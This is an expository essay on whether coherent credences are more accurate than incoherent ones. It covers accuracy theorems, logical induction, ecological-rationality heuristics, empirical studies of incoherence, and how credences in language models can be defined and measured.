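Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total error is the sum of the errors for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from much weaker conditions. But the accuracy argument fails if the weight on each claim's error varies with how the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports this objection from Ben Levinstein, who points out that how much a claim matters can vary in this way. For example, beliefs about a stranger's well-being matter far more in a world where you go on to fall in love with that person.

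### Where accuracy and evidence pull apart

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson constructed a case in which following the accuracy argument seems to be a mistake. You know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Your credence in heads is correctly 0.7, but your credence in tails is 0.6. By the theorem, some coherent pairs are more accurate than yours however the coin lands, but under squared error none of them keeps the 0.7 for heads. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails, which contradicts what you know about the coin.

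The sensible repair is 0.7 and 0.3. That pair would be less accurate than your present one if the coin landed tails, but it has a lower expected error given the known chance (0.42 against 0.51). Pettigrew has proved a theorem that covers this kind of repair, comparing expected accuracy under each chance the evidence allows. Incoherent credences therefore remain open to criticism despite Easwaran and Fitelson's case, but a reasoner who wants to fix them has to consult the evidence and not just move to the nearest coherent credences.

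The argument also assumes that having a credence does not change whether the claim is true. A mind reader might control whether some claim is true and make you inaccurate unless you give the claim a credence of 0.8 and its negation 0.1. Those credences are incoherent, but they would then be the most accurate ones you can have. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the accuracy argument doesn't apply in such cases.

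Accuracy gives less support to the rule that outright beliefs should be consistent. Suppose that believing a truth earns 1 point, believing a falsehood loses 2, and having no opinion scores 0. Anyone who believes two claims that can't both be true scores either −1 or −4, and would have done better to believe neither. But in a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose holds ten beliefs that can't all be true, and still is guaranteed $9-2=7$ points, because nine of them are true. If the penalty for falsehoods is larger, a big enough lottery still guarantees a positive score. So a person who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods can have good reason to hold inconsistent beliefs, while their credences (0.9 for each ticket losing) remain coherent.

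### Planning to learn

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the accuracy argument to conditionalization in 2006. They imagined a reasoner who will learn exactly one thing from a known list, such as whether the barometer has fallen or stayed steady, and must plan now what to believe in each case. They proved that, under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are the ones that conditionalize.

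Suppose the forecaster with the barometer has these credences:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Barometer steady | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Conditionalizing means assigning rain a probability of 0.8 if the barometer falls and 0.2 if it stays steady. The forecaster expects a squared error of 0.16 from this plan. Ignoring the barometer and staying at 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. Trusting the barometer completely, and moving to 1 or 0, has an expected squared error of 0.20, because the forecaster thinks the barometer will mislead one time in five.

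These expected errors come from the forecaster's own table. Suppose the barometer actually works backward, so that rain follows 20% of falls and 80% of steady readings. Someone who conditionalizes on the table will have an average error of 0.52, and would do much better by staying at 0.5. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns which plan looks best to the forecaster. Beddor likewise argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that, even if expected-accuracy arguments succeed, a person's credences could still be highly unreliable.

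Ray Briggs and Pettigrew gave an argument that doesn't rely on the reasoner's own expectations. They add the accuracy of the reasoner's prior (the credences held before the evidence arrives) to the accuracy of the credences the plan leads to. If the plan does not conditionalize, some other combination of prior and plan has a higher total whatever happens. This guarantee is in one way stronger than a result about the reasoner's expectations, but the better combination may start from a different prior, and the argument doesn't show whether the reasoner's current prior is any good.

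Both results also assume that the evidence is a definite proposition learned with certainty. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience often provides no such proposition. A glimpse of a cloud through a dirty window may make rain seem more likely even though the observer has not learned any particular proposition for certain. Bayesians have proposed several rules for updating beliefs in such cases, and they disagree about which one accuracy supports.

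### What the theorems leave open

The accuracy theorem shows that for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate. It does not show that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent people. A coherent pair of credences is certain to have a lower squared error than Tess's only if its credence in rain is between about 0.49 and 0.51. Every other coherent pair does worse than hers in at least one kind of weather. For example, Ruth's pair is coherent, but on a wet day her error is more than three times Tess's.

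The guaranteed improvement is also small here. In the town where it rains on 80% of days, Tess's average error is 0.52. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce it to 0.50, while finding out how often it rains and moving to 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.32. If Tess has an hour to improve her forecasts, she should spend it on the weather records.

This gap between being coherent and being right is widest for a reasoner's prior beliefs. The probability axioms and conditionalization permit almost any prior, which philosophers call the problem of the priors. Beddor describes a man, Ira, who is certain before seeing any evidence that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira's credences are coherent because he gives credence 0 to anything that conflicts with these beliefs. He also follows conditionalization perfectly, so he will never change his mind, because a credence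 of 1 stays at 1 after any evidence he didn't consider impossible. In another version, Ira has coherent credences that make him less confident the next emerald will be green the more green emeralds he sees.

Subjective Bayesians accept that Ira is rational. Objective Bayesians want extra rules to exclude him, and they have proposed several.

One proposal forbids certainty about anything except necessary truths. Beddor objects that Ira could then give the cheese theory a credence of 99%, which still seems irrational. But the rule does help, because evidence can now change his credence. If he gets evidence a thousand times more likely on the ordinary view of the moon than on the cheese theory, his credence in the cheese theory falls from 99% to about 9%. Evidence of this kind will not help in the case where Ira reasons backward about emeralds, because every green emerald makes him expect the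 next one to be some other color.

Another proposal, the Principal Principle, ties a person's credences to what they think the objective chances are. It works well for the trick coin. But someone who starts with absurd opinions about the chances can also satisfy it.

The principle of indifference goes much further and requires a reasoner with no evidence to spread its credence evenly over the possibilities. Pettigrew derives it from a desire to avoid the worst outcome. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have a summed squared error of 0.50 whether or not it rains, while any other coherent pair could have a larger error. But this takes caution to an extreme. Someone who always avoided the worst case would choose a certain £2 over a bet that pays either £1 or £1,000,000.

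Indifference also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Rain gets 1/2 if the options are rain and no rain, but 2/3 if they are heavy rain, light rain and no rain. Indifference can also make learning impossible. Suppose each of ten emeralds is either green or not green, and we start with the same credence in every possible sequence. After we see nine green emeralds, our credence that the tenth is green is still 1/2.

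A defender of coherence could reply that logic has the same limitation. A valid argument from false premises can have a false conclusion, and nobody thinks this makes validity worthless. The comparison is apt, but it implies that coherence is only part of what makes beliefs good. Something else has to separate Ira from a sensible person, and Beddor suggests that good priors are ones that reliably track the world.

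### The cost of knowing all of logic

A coherent reasoner must also know every logical consequence of what it believes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the probability axioms require a reasoner to be at least as confident in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of zero. A person who has not calculated the digit and gives the claim 10% is therefore incoherent, even though 10% seems right.

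We can settle uncertainty about the weather by looking outside, but we settle uncertainty about a digit of π by calculating, so there is no new observation to conditionalize on. Yet people reason well about such questions all the time. Mathematicians, for example, often have good evidence for a conjecture that nobody has proved.

The Dutch book argument also gives strange results here, because a bettor who has calculated the digit can make a sure profit from somebody who has not by betting on the right answer. The other person loses because they know less mathematics, which does not show that they are irrational. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the same work, credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that such bets make de Finetti's condition implausibly strong.

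Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit what the bettor can do. They imagine a market for bets on mathematical statements.

1. Each day the reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite list of statements. The price is its credence, and a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true.
2. In the background, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.
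3. Traders buy and sell at the announced prices. Each trader is a computer program whose running time may grow only at a moderate rate (no faster than some fixed power of the number of days).
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. At each stage, "possible" means not yet excluded by what the theorem prover has listed.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. It may lose some money to a trader who knows a digit it doesn't, but no such trader can make money from it forever by spotting a pattern in its mistakes.

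This condition implies that the reasoner's credence in each statement eventually settles on a value, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the reasoner's credence that a far-off digit is a 7 must approach 10%, because a trader could profit from any lasting difference between the price and the frequency of 7s. The condition also implies that the reasoner's credences become fully coherent given unlimited time, and that it learns to give high credence to families of provable statements long before the theorem prover reaches them.

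Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition. Each day the program combines a growing collection of traders, each with a budget, into one. It then searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, so its total gain can never exceed 1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so this limit means that no single trader can.

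This is an impressive answer to the objection that coherence is impossible for a reasoner with limited computing power. But the guarantees hold only eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no computer program can calculate in general how long that will take. A reasoner could give nonsensical credences for the first million days and still count as a logical inductor. They say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. So an evaluator cannot use the theory to decide whether a particular person's or machine's current credences are good.

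Later work extends the approach from beliefs to choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) considers an agent that faces a long series of decisions and can't work out the best option in each. Very roughly, the agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do, and follow the ones whose recommendations yield the rewards they predict. This is still a theory of ideal reasoning, but the agent judges hypotheses by their track record.

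### Small worlds and large ones

In 1954 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, limited his axioms to what he called small worlds, in which the reasoner can list every possible state of affairs and every consequence of each action. A lottery is a small world. Savage gave playing chess and planning a picnic as examples of problems outside this category. To apply the theory to a whole life, a person would have to settle in advance what to do in every possible situation, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous".

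Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, uses chess and a picnic to illustrate two separate limits. Chess has fixed rules and a known set of possible games, but with about $10^{120}$ games, there are far too many for anyone to examine. When planning a picnic, nobody can list everything that might happen. The guests may bring a dog or the bridge may be closed, and a planner cannot assign probabilities to possibilities they have not thought of.

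Coherence becomes harder to check as the number of claims grows. The linear program that measures a sure profit needs a list of all possible outcomes. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a billion combinations, and each further claim doubles the number. Gigerenzer cites proofs that checking probabilities for consistency, even approximately, is computationally intractable in large networks of related claims. He concludes that coherence cannot be a universal duty, because "ought" implies "can" and no mind or machine can do what the axioms require.

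This conclusion is too strong in one respect, because a reasoner can be coherent without checking. A forecaster could simulate a thousand possible days on a computer and set the credence in each claim to the share of those days on which it is true. The credences will be coherent however many claims the forecaster considers, because they all come from the same thousand days. The simulation might still be badly wrong about the weather. The method also does not help with unproved mathematics, where the difficulty is knowing which possibilities are consistent.

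Partial checks are also useful. If a bettor can make a sure profit from three of someone's credences, the whole set is incoherent, however large it is. Researchers who test language models with Dutch books rely on this when they ask about small groups of related claims. Finding no conflict within a small group is much weaker evidence that the whole set is coherent, because those credences may conflict with untested ones.

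The picnic problem is harder to answer. A planner can always add "something else happens" to the list of possibilities and give it a credence that makes the total 1. But the planner can't use coherence to decide how large that credence should be, or what to do if something unexpected happens. Gigerenzer's objection seems right here. The axioms still apply to the possibilities on the list, but most of the difficulty is in making the list.

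### Getting closer to coherence

If nobody can be fully coherent, a natural response is to try to be as coherent as possible. Anyone who recommends this has to show that each step toward coherence brings some benefit, because partly achieving an ideal can be useless, as half a bridge is for crossing a river.

According to *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona extended both traditional arguments for coherence, from accuracy and from Dutch books, to reasoners who can't be fully coherent. They found that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, and that a reasoner can choose one that also reduces the sure loss from betting.

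Suppose Tess can't manage 0.5 and 0.5 but gets halfway there, to 0.55 and 0.55. The bettor's sure profit falls from 0.10 to 0.05 per unit staked, and her summed squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather. Any step straight toward the nearest coherent point has both benefits, even if she doesn't reach it.

If Tess instead lowers her credence in rain to 0.3 and keeps 0.6 for no rain, her credences add up to 0.9. The bettor's sure profit is again only 0.05, so by that measure she has improved just as much. But her error on a wet day rises to 0.85, and in the rainy town her average error rises from 0.52 to 0.73. A lower incoherence score is therefore not evidence of better beliefs unless we know how the reasoner achieved it.

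*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) raises a related objection to Staffel's use of betting losses. If a bettor could exploit someone, that person's credences certainly guide action worse than they need to, but the amount the bettor could win is a poor measure of how badly they guide it. For example, a bettor can exploit Owen but not Ruth, even though Owen's forecasts are far more useful. The paper proposes measuring practical value with strictly proper scoring rules instead. If the rules for practical value and accuracy are similar enough, some small step toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

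These results compare one set of credences with another but do not cover how a reasoner gets from the first to the second. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that for reasoners with limited time and memory, the methods that produce more coherent beliefs often do not produce more accurate ones.

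## Whether limited reasoners gain accuracy by giving up coherence

People seldom have the time or information to work out probabilities, so they rely on rules of thumb, or heuristics. From the 1970s on, many researchers saw heuristics mainly as a source of error, because people who use them sometimes break the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer thinks those rules are the wrong test. He calls a heuristic "ecologically rational" to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where people use it, and he notes that this view has much in common with Goldman's reliabilism.

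Retailers, for example, can predict which customers will buy again by using a statistical model of each customer's purchases, or they can assume that anyone who has bought nothing for nine months won't return, as experienced managers tend to do. When Wübben and von Wangenheim compared the two methods in 2008, the nine-month rule made better predictions. The same rule would work badly for a car dealer, whose most loyal customers may go years between purchases. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, accordingly hold that no strategy is rational or irrational in itself. A researcher has to specify a task and an environment and then test whether another strategy does better there.

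### Deciding on one good reason

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a three-step heuristic called take-the-best in 1996. It uses a few facts (or "cues") about each of two things to judge which has more of some quality, such as which of two cities is larger.

1. Put the cues in order of validity. The validity of a cue is the share of cases in which it pointed to the right answer, out of all the cases in which it pointed to either answer. With $C$ correct inferences and $W$ wrong ones,

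$$v=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

If only one city in each of 100 pairs has a top-league soccer team, and that city is the larger one in 85 of the pairs, the soccer cue has a validity of 0.85.

2. Go down the list and stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ. If neither is a national capital, that cue doesn't help. If only one has a soccer team, stop there.
3. Judge that the city with this cue in its favor is larger.

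Someone who follows this rule never finds out which city has a university or considers whether cities with universities also tend to have soccer teams. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and accounts for overlap between cues, so we might expect it to do better than the rule.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report a comparison on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. On the new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, tallying 69%, and regression 68%. Tallying counts the cues in favor of each option and gives them equal weight. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. Its three-point lead over regression is small, but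 experienced decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's team asked to guess the result expected it to lose by five to ten points.

More powerful methods did not do better on the question about cities. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other machine-learning methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but it lost when they learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favors methods that memorize. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

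### Why ignoring information can help

When someone estimates a quantity from a limited sample, the expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample to another. Noise is random variation that no method can remove. Gigerenzer illustrates bias and variance with darts. A player whose darts land close together, slightly to one side of the bull's-eye, has some bias but little variance. Another player's darts may scatter evenly around the bull's-eye, with no bias but a lot of variance. A typical dart from the first player can still land closer to the bull's-eye.

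Suppose two newcomers want to estimate the chance of rain in a town where it rains on 80% of days. One records the weather for five days and uses the share of days that were wet. This estimate is unbiased, but if the days are independent, its variance is $0.8\times0.2/5=0.032$. The other ignores the weather and guesses 70%, which is typical of the region. This guess has a squared bias of $0.1^2=0.01$ and no variance, so its expected squared error is lower. The two methods are equally accurate when the record covers 16 days, and a longer record is more accurate than the guess. Ignoring the record helped only because the record was short and the guess was fairly close. If the second newcomer had guessed 50%, even a two-day record would have been more accurate.

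Regression has a similar problem with small samples. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and those estimates partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best only has to rank the cues, and this simplification often adds little or no bias. If the best weights for four yes-or-no cues are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the weighted formula and take-the-best will always agree. Şimşek (2013) examined 51 real data sets and found that in half of them, at least 90% of the comparisons met this condition or one of two others that also guarantee agreement.

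However, low bias does not guarantee accurate predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias, but it still predicted worse than a version of the rule that allowed for overlap between cues. In another environment they constructed, the result was reversed. With enough data, complex methods usually predict better. This limits how far the findings apply to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, although even they may have little information about a particular question.

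The findings also do not show that discarding information is best. A third newcomer who combined the regional figure with the five-day record, giving the regional figure three-quarters of the weight, would have an expected error of about 0.0076, lower than with either method alone. A Bayesian with a sensible prior does roughly the same thing. Take-the-best and tallying are mathematically limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which the prior is so strong that no data can change it. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses the two heuristics as weaker priors in a regression, so they guide predictions when data are scarce and lose influence as data accumulate.

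Take-the-best is also more coherent than its reputation suggests. Someone using it ranks cities by the first cue on which they differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter on which they differ, so the judgments can't contradict one another. The comparison with regression therefore shows that a reasoner can sometimes gain accuracy by using less information, which is different from being less coherent.

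### Three cities in a circle

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues for the second kind of gain. He starts from a weakness of take-the-best, which counts a city as larger if it wins on the most valid cue, however badly it does on the others. One repair is to keep going down the list of cues, giving a point to whichever city each cue favors, until one city is two points ahead.

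Thorstad applies this rule to three cities and five cues, where a higher number suggests a larger city:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- **A against B:** the first cue is a tie and the second favors B. The last three favor A, which gets two points ahead at the fifth cue. The reasoner judges that A is larger than B.
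- **B against C:** the first cue favors C and the next three favor B, which is two points ahead at the fourth. The reasoner judges that B is larger than C.
- **C against A:** the first two cues both favor C, and the reasoner stops. The judgment is that C is larger than A.

These three judgments can't all be true. The reasoner went wrong by looking at more evidence for some pairs than for others. The last comparison left out the three cues that favor A over C. Someone who counted all five cues every time would rank A first, B second and C third, but would need 15 cue comparisons instead of 11. So the circle results from saving effort, and a reasoner with unlimited time could avoid it. Thorstad doubts that a limited reasoner can avoid such circles without a lot more effort or some loss of accuracy.

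A circle always contains at least one error, but also at least one correct judgment, whereas a consistent reasoner can get all three pairs wrong. Accuracy depends on how often the rule is right over many pairs, which Thorstad did not test. He argues that the two-point rule is probably more accurate than take-the-best because it turns into tallying as the required lead grows, and tallying often does about as well as regression. This argument is weak because tallying did slightly worse than take-the-best in the 20 comparisons above.

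Better support comes from a similar rule that Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss, in which the reasoner stops as soon as any two cues favor the same option. This rule produces the same circle when applied to Thorstad's table. They report that it works well when people know little about which cues are valid and looking up cues takes little effort, while take-the-best does as well or better when the cues overlap heavily. A reasoner may well gain accuracy by using a sometimes incoherent rule in the first kind of environment, but not when the cues overlap heavily.

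### Complexity and variety

Thorstad gives two general reasons to expect such trade-offs. One is that more complex reasoners can handle more information but can't use all of it every time. They have to choose what to consider, and different choices can lead to conflicting judgments about the same thing. He points out that researchers have found fewer kinds of incoherence in other animals than in humans, and none in plants. This fits his explanation, but it is not strong evidence, since a plant makes few judgments that could conflict.

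The other reason is that no heuristic works everywhere, so a reasoner with several is more likely to have a suitable one for each problem. But two heuristics may give different answers to the same question. Thorstad imagines someone who buys cereal every week for an aunt, Edna. The shopper thinks hard on the first trip, concludes that Edna would prefer the muesli to the granola, and relies on memory in the following weeks. Over the months the muesli boxes shrink and the price rises. One week the shopper thinks hard again and decides that Edna would prefer the granola, although neither the cereals nor Edna's tastes have changed since the week before. A shopper who used one simple rule every week, judging by quality alone, would avoid this inconsistency but keep buying the wrong cereal.

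This example is a less convincing case of incoherence than the circle of cities, where someone can hold all three judgments at the same time. The shopper replaces an outdated belief with a better one and need not hold both at once, so the conflict is between last week's belief and this week's. Thorstad replies that this isn't an ordinary change of mind, because no new evidence about the cereals arrived that week. That is true, but we would hardly advise the shopper to keep the old belief for the sake of consistency.

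Thorstad's trade-off arises in choosing among methods for producing credences, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems about small steps toward coherence. He claims only that it occurs often. Even so, it is a problem for the view that people with limited abilities should be as coherent as they can. If the most coherent method available is less accurate than another, someone who recommends it has to explain why coherence is worth the lost accuracy. Someone who treats coherence as one aim among several avoids this problem, but has to say how much accuracy to give up for it. The trade-off would matter less if incoherence were very harmful in itself, and researchers have looked for evidence of such harm in people.

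### What incoherence costs people

The standard warning about incoherent preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again but less money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that this happens. They found 107 articles, none of which demonstrated a person becoming a money pump.

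They also searched for research on preference reversals. In a typical experiment, people consider two gambles that are worth almost the same on average. One has a 35/36 chance of winning \$4 and a 1/36 chance of losing \$1. The other has an 11/36 chance of winning \$16 and a 25/36 chance of losing \$1.50. Many people would rather play the first but put a higher price on the second.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose someone prefers the first gamble but prices it at \$3 and the second at \$5. The trader sells them the second gamble for \$5, gives them the first in exchange for it, and then buys the first back for \$3. The person has lost \$2 and has no gamble.

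Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether people lost anything by reversing their preferences. In one, 33% of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, a group's reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, only 2 of 54 people were still reversing their preferences after three rounds. In the fourth, reversals were rare to begin with and did not become rarer, but the average loss from each fell by 39%.

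Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people bet more favorably on two events both happening than on just one of them happening. The bets were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983. Arkes and colleagues say these two studies come closest to showing that incoherence harms people.

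These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 1,032 articles on preference reversals that did not test for harm are no evidence that the reversals are harmless. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that many researchers thought the harm was too obvious to need testing, and that others may have looked for it, found none and been unable to publish.

In the four studies that did test for a cost, people lost money, and most of them then became more coherent. This suggests that incoherence can be expensive when somebody exploits it, and that people can often correct it quickly when they see the losses. They may not correct it otherwise. Somebody who overpays for insurance because of inconsistent preferences, for example, may never find out. In a 2010 experiment with real money but no trader to exploit the reversals, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that the reversals did not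 decline over six rounds.

Some evidence links incoherence with better results. In 2011, Berg, Eckel and Johnson tested more than 800 people on 72 problems and found that those whose choices were inconsistent over time, or broke the rules of expected utility, earned more on average. But these studies of gambling and trading mostly measure preferences and money, so we can learn little from them about whether coherent people have more accurate beliefs.

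### The economists and the cancer test

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this directly in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, 123 of them economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

To measure coherence, the interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have the disease. The interviewer then asked for two probabilities, the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. By the definition of conditional probability,

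$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{cancer})}=\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive})}=\frac{0.025}{0.05}=\frac{1}{2}$$

So the first answer should be half of the second. The published estimates, 34% and 68%, meet this condition, but so would 10% and 20%. The researchers measured accuracy with two other questions, about a man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7%) and of dying from it (2.8%).

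The correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.04, practically zero. The 24 men whose answers were perfectly coherent were typically wrong about the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the rest. Forty-five men made a serious logical error. For instance, 36 put the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer above 50%, which is impossible if twice as many men test positive as have the disease. On average, these 45 estimated the lifetime risks more accurately than the others.

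One objection is that the two measures test different things. A man can be good at arithmetic with figures he has just heard and know nothing about how many men die of prostate cancer. The researchers deliberately used separate questions for each measure so that neither score would depend on the other. They also tried a broader measure of accuracy that included the answers to the coherence questions, and again found no sign that coherent men were more accurate. This partly answers the objection, but all the questions were about prostate cancer.

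The sample of 125 complete sets of answers was large enough to rule out a strong link on this topic. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.13, so a weak positive link remains possible. But one disease and one profession are too few to support a general conclusion. In other groups, including superforecasters and the language models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, accuracy and coherence tended to go together.

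Coherence is most useful to a reasoner who already has some true beliefs to reason from. Arkes and colleagues describe a species of fish whose males watch their rivals fight. If a male sees A beat B and B beat C, he can infer that A is stronger than C without seeing them fight, and avoid a dangerous contest with A.

They also describe a study in which lawyers and law students read realistic rape cases and estimated the probability that the defendant was the source of a DNA trace. When the case files gave the test's error rates as conditional probabilities, 13% of the lawyers and 1% of the students got the right answer. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, 68% of the lawyers and 44% of the students did. The right answer followed from the figures by Bayes's theorem, so in this task the people who reasoned coherently from them were also accurate.

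## What counts as a belief in a language model

The economists who answered questions about prostate cancer plainly had beliefs, so researchers could ask how accurate and coherent those beliefs were. It is less obvious that a language model has beliefs. Its answers can be true or false, but that isn't enough to show that it believes them, since a dictionary can contain mistakes without believing anything.

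*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks when the coherence standard applies to a language model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because no rule about beliefs applies to it. Anyone who wants to call a model irrational first has to show that such rules apply to it.

### From predicting text to aiming at truth

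Hofweber and colleagues think that a model can contain information, such as what the capital of France is, without having beliefs, just as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything. They grant that some states inside a model represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief.

One answer is that a belief is a state that counts as correct or incorrect depending on whether it is true. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. If I only imagine it, there is nothing wrong with my imagining just because it is false.

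Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. On this view, a state inside the model works as it should if it improves those predictions. Accurate information about the world usually improves them, but a simpler, inaccurate picture would be better if it predicted the text better. Such a state would therefore not be a belief, because beliefs are correct only if they are true.

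Such a model is not required to be coherent either. Its training text contains contradictions, and a model that captured the text faithfully would reproduce them. Hofweber and colleagues think people are different because we learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when our evidence about it conflicts.

Further training can change the function of a model's internal states. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the training favors states that contribute to true answers, and truth can become part of their function. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text that developers chose for being true, might have the same effect. Training it on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. This resembles Graham's account of how perception acquired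 its function.

If a model's states aim at truth, they should also be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. The accuracy argument also applies to the model's credences as it does to a person's. Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this reasoning to conditionalization, because they think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. That seems too strict for a model that is given documents during a conversation, since a document can change its answers much as it would change a reader's mind.

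### Three ways to measure a credence

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence applies to a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and adding up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, $as(p)$, and all those that dissent, $ds(p)$. The model's credence is the share of assent:

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

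Suppose a model is asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" a probability of 0.05. The other 0.50 goes to replies such as "I can't predict the weather", which the formula ignores. The model's credence in rain is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. A full calculation would also include answers such as "yeah" and "indeed", but counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

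This definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent, as it should. The credence in no rain comes from a separate question, and if the model's answer to that question gave 0.3, its credences in rain and no rain would add up to 1.2. But the formula also produces a number for a model that only predicts text, which has no beliefs according to Hofweber and colleagues' own argument. So producing a number is not evidence that a model believes anything.

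Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same formula because it leaves out replies like "probably" and "unsure". If the other 0.50 in the example went to "unsure", the formula would still give 0.9, although the model would seem far less confident. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such phrases deliberately, so that an evaluator can compare a model's hedging with its credence. That is a sensible reason, but 0.9 is still a poor description of a model that gives half its probability to "unsure".

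An evaluator can instead ask the model to state a probability in words. This needs no access to the model's internal numbers, but the model picks its words partly at random, so asking again might produce a different figure. The model might also be imitating the way a well-calibrated person talks.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its credence would be about 95%. But the count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 1, the usual setting in training, "yes" is nine times as likely as "no" in the rain example. At 0.5 it is 81 times as likely, and "yes" makes up about 99% of the yes-or-no answers. At 2 it is only three times as likely, and the share falls to 75%. The share changes even though the model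 has the same information about the weather. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 avoids the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would guarantee that even those frequencies reflect a credence.

### How far the measures disagree

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared measures of confidence in 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedging phrases, and finally stated percentages. Without the answer options, hedging phrases were better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were very poor, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.49 for hedging phrases and 0.54 for token probabilities.

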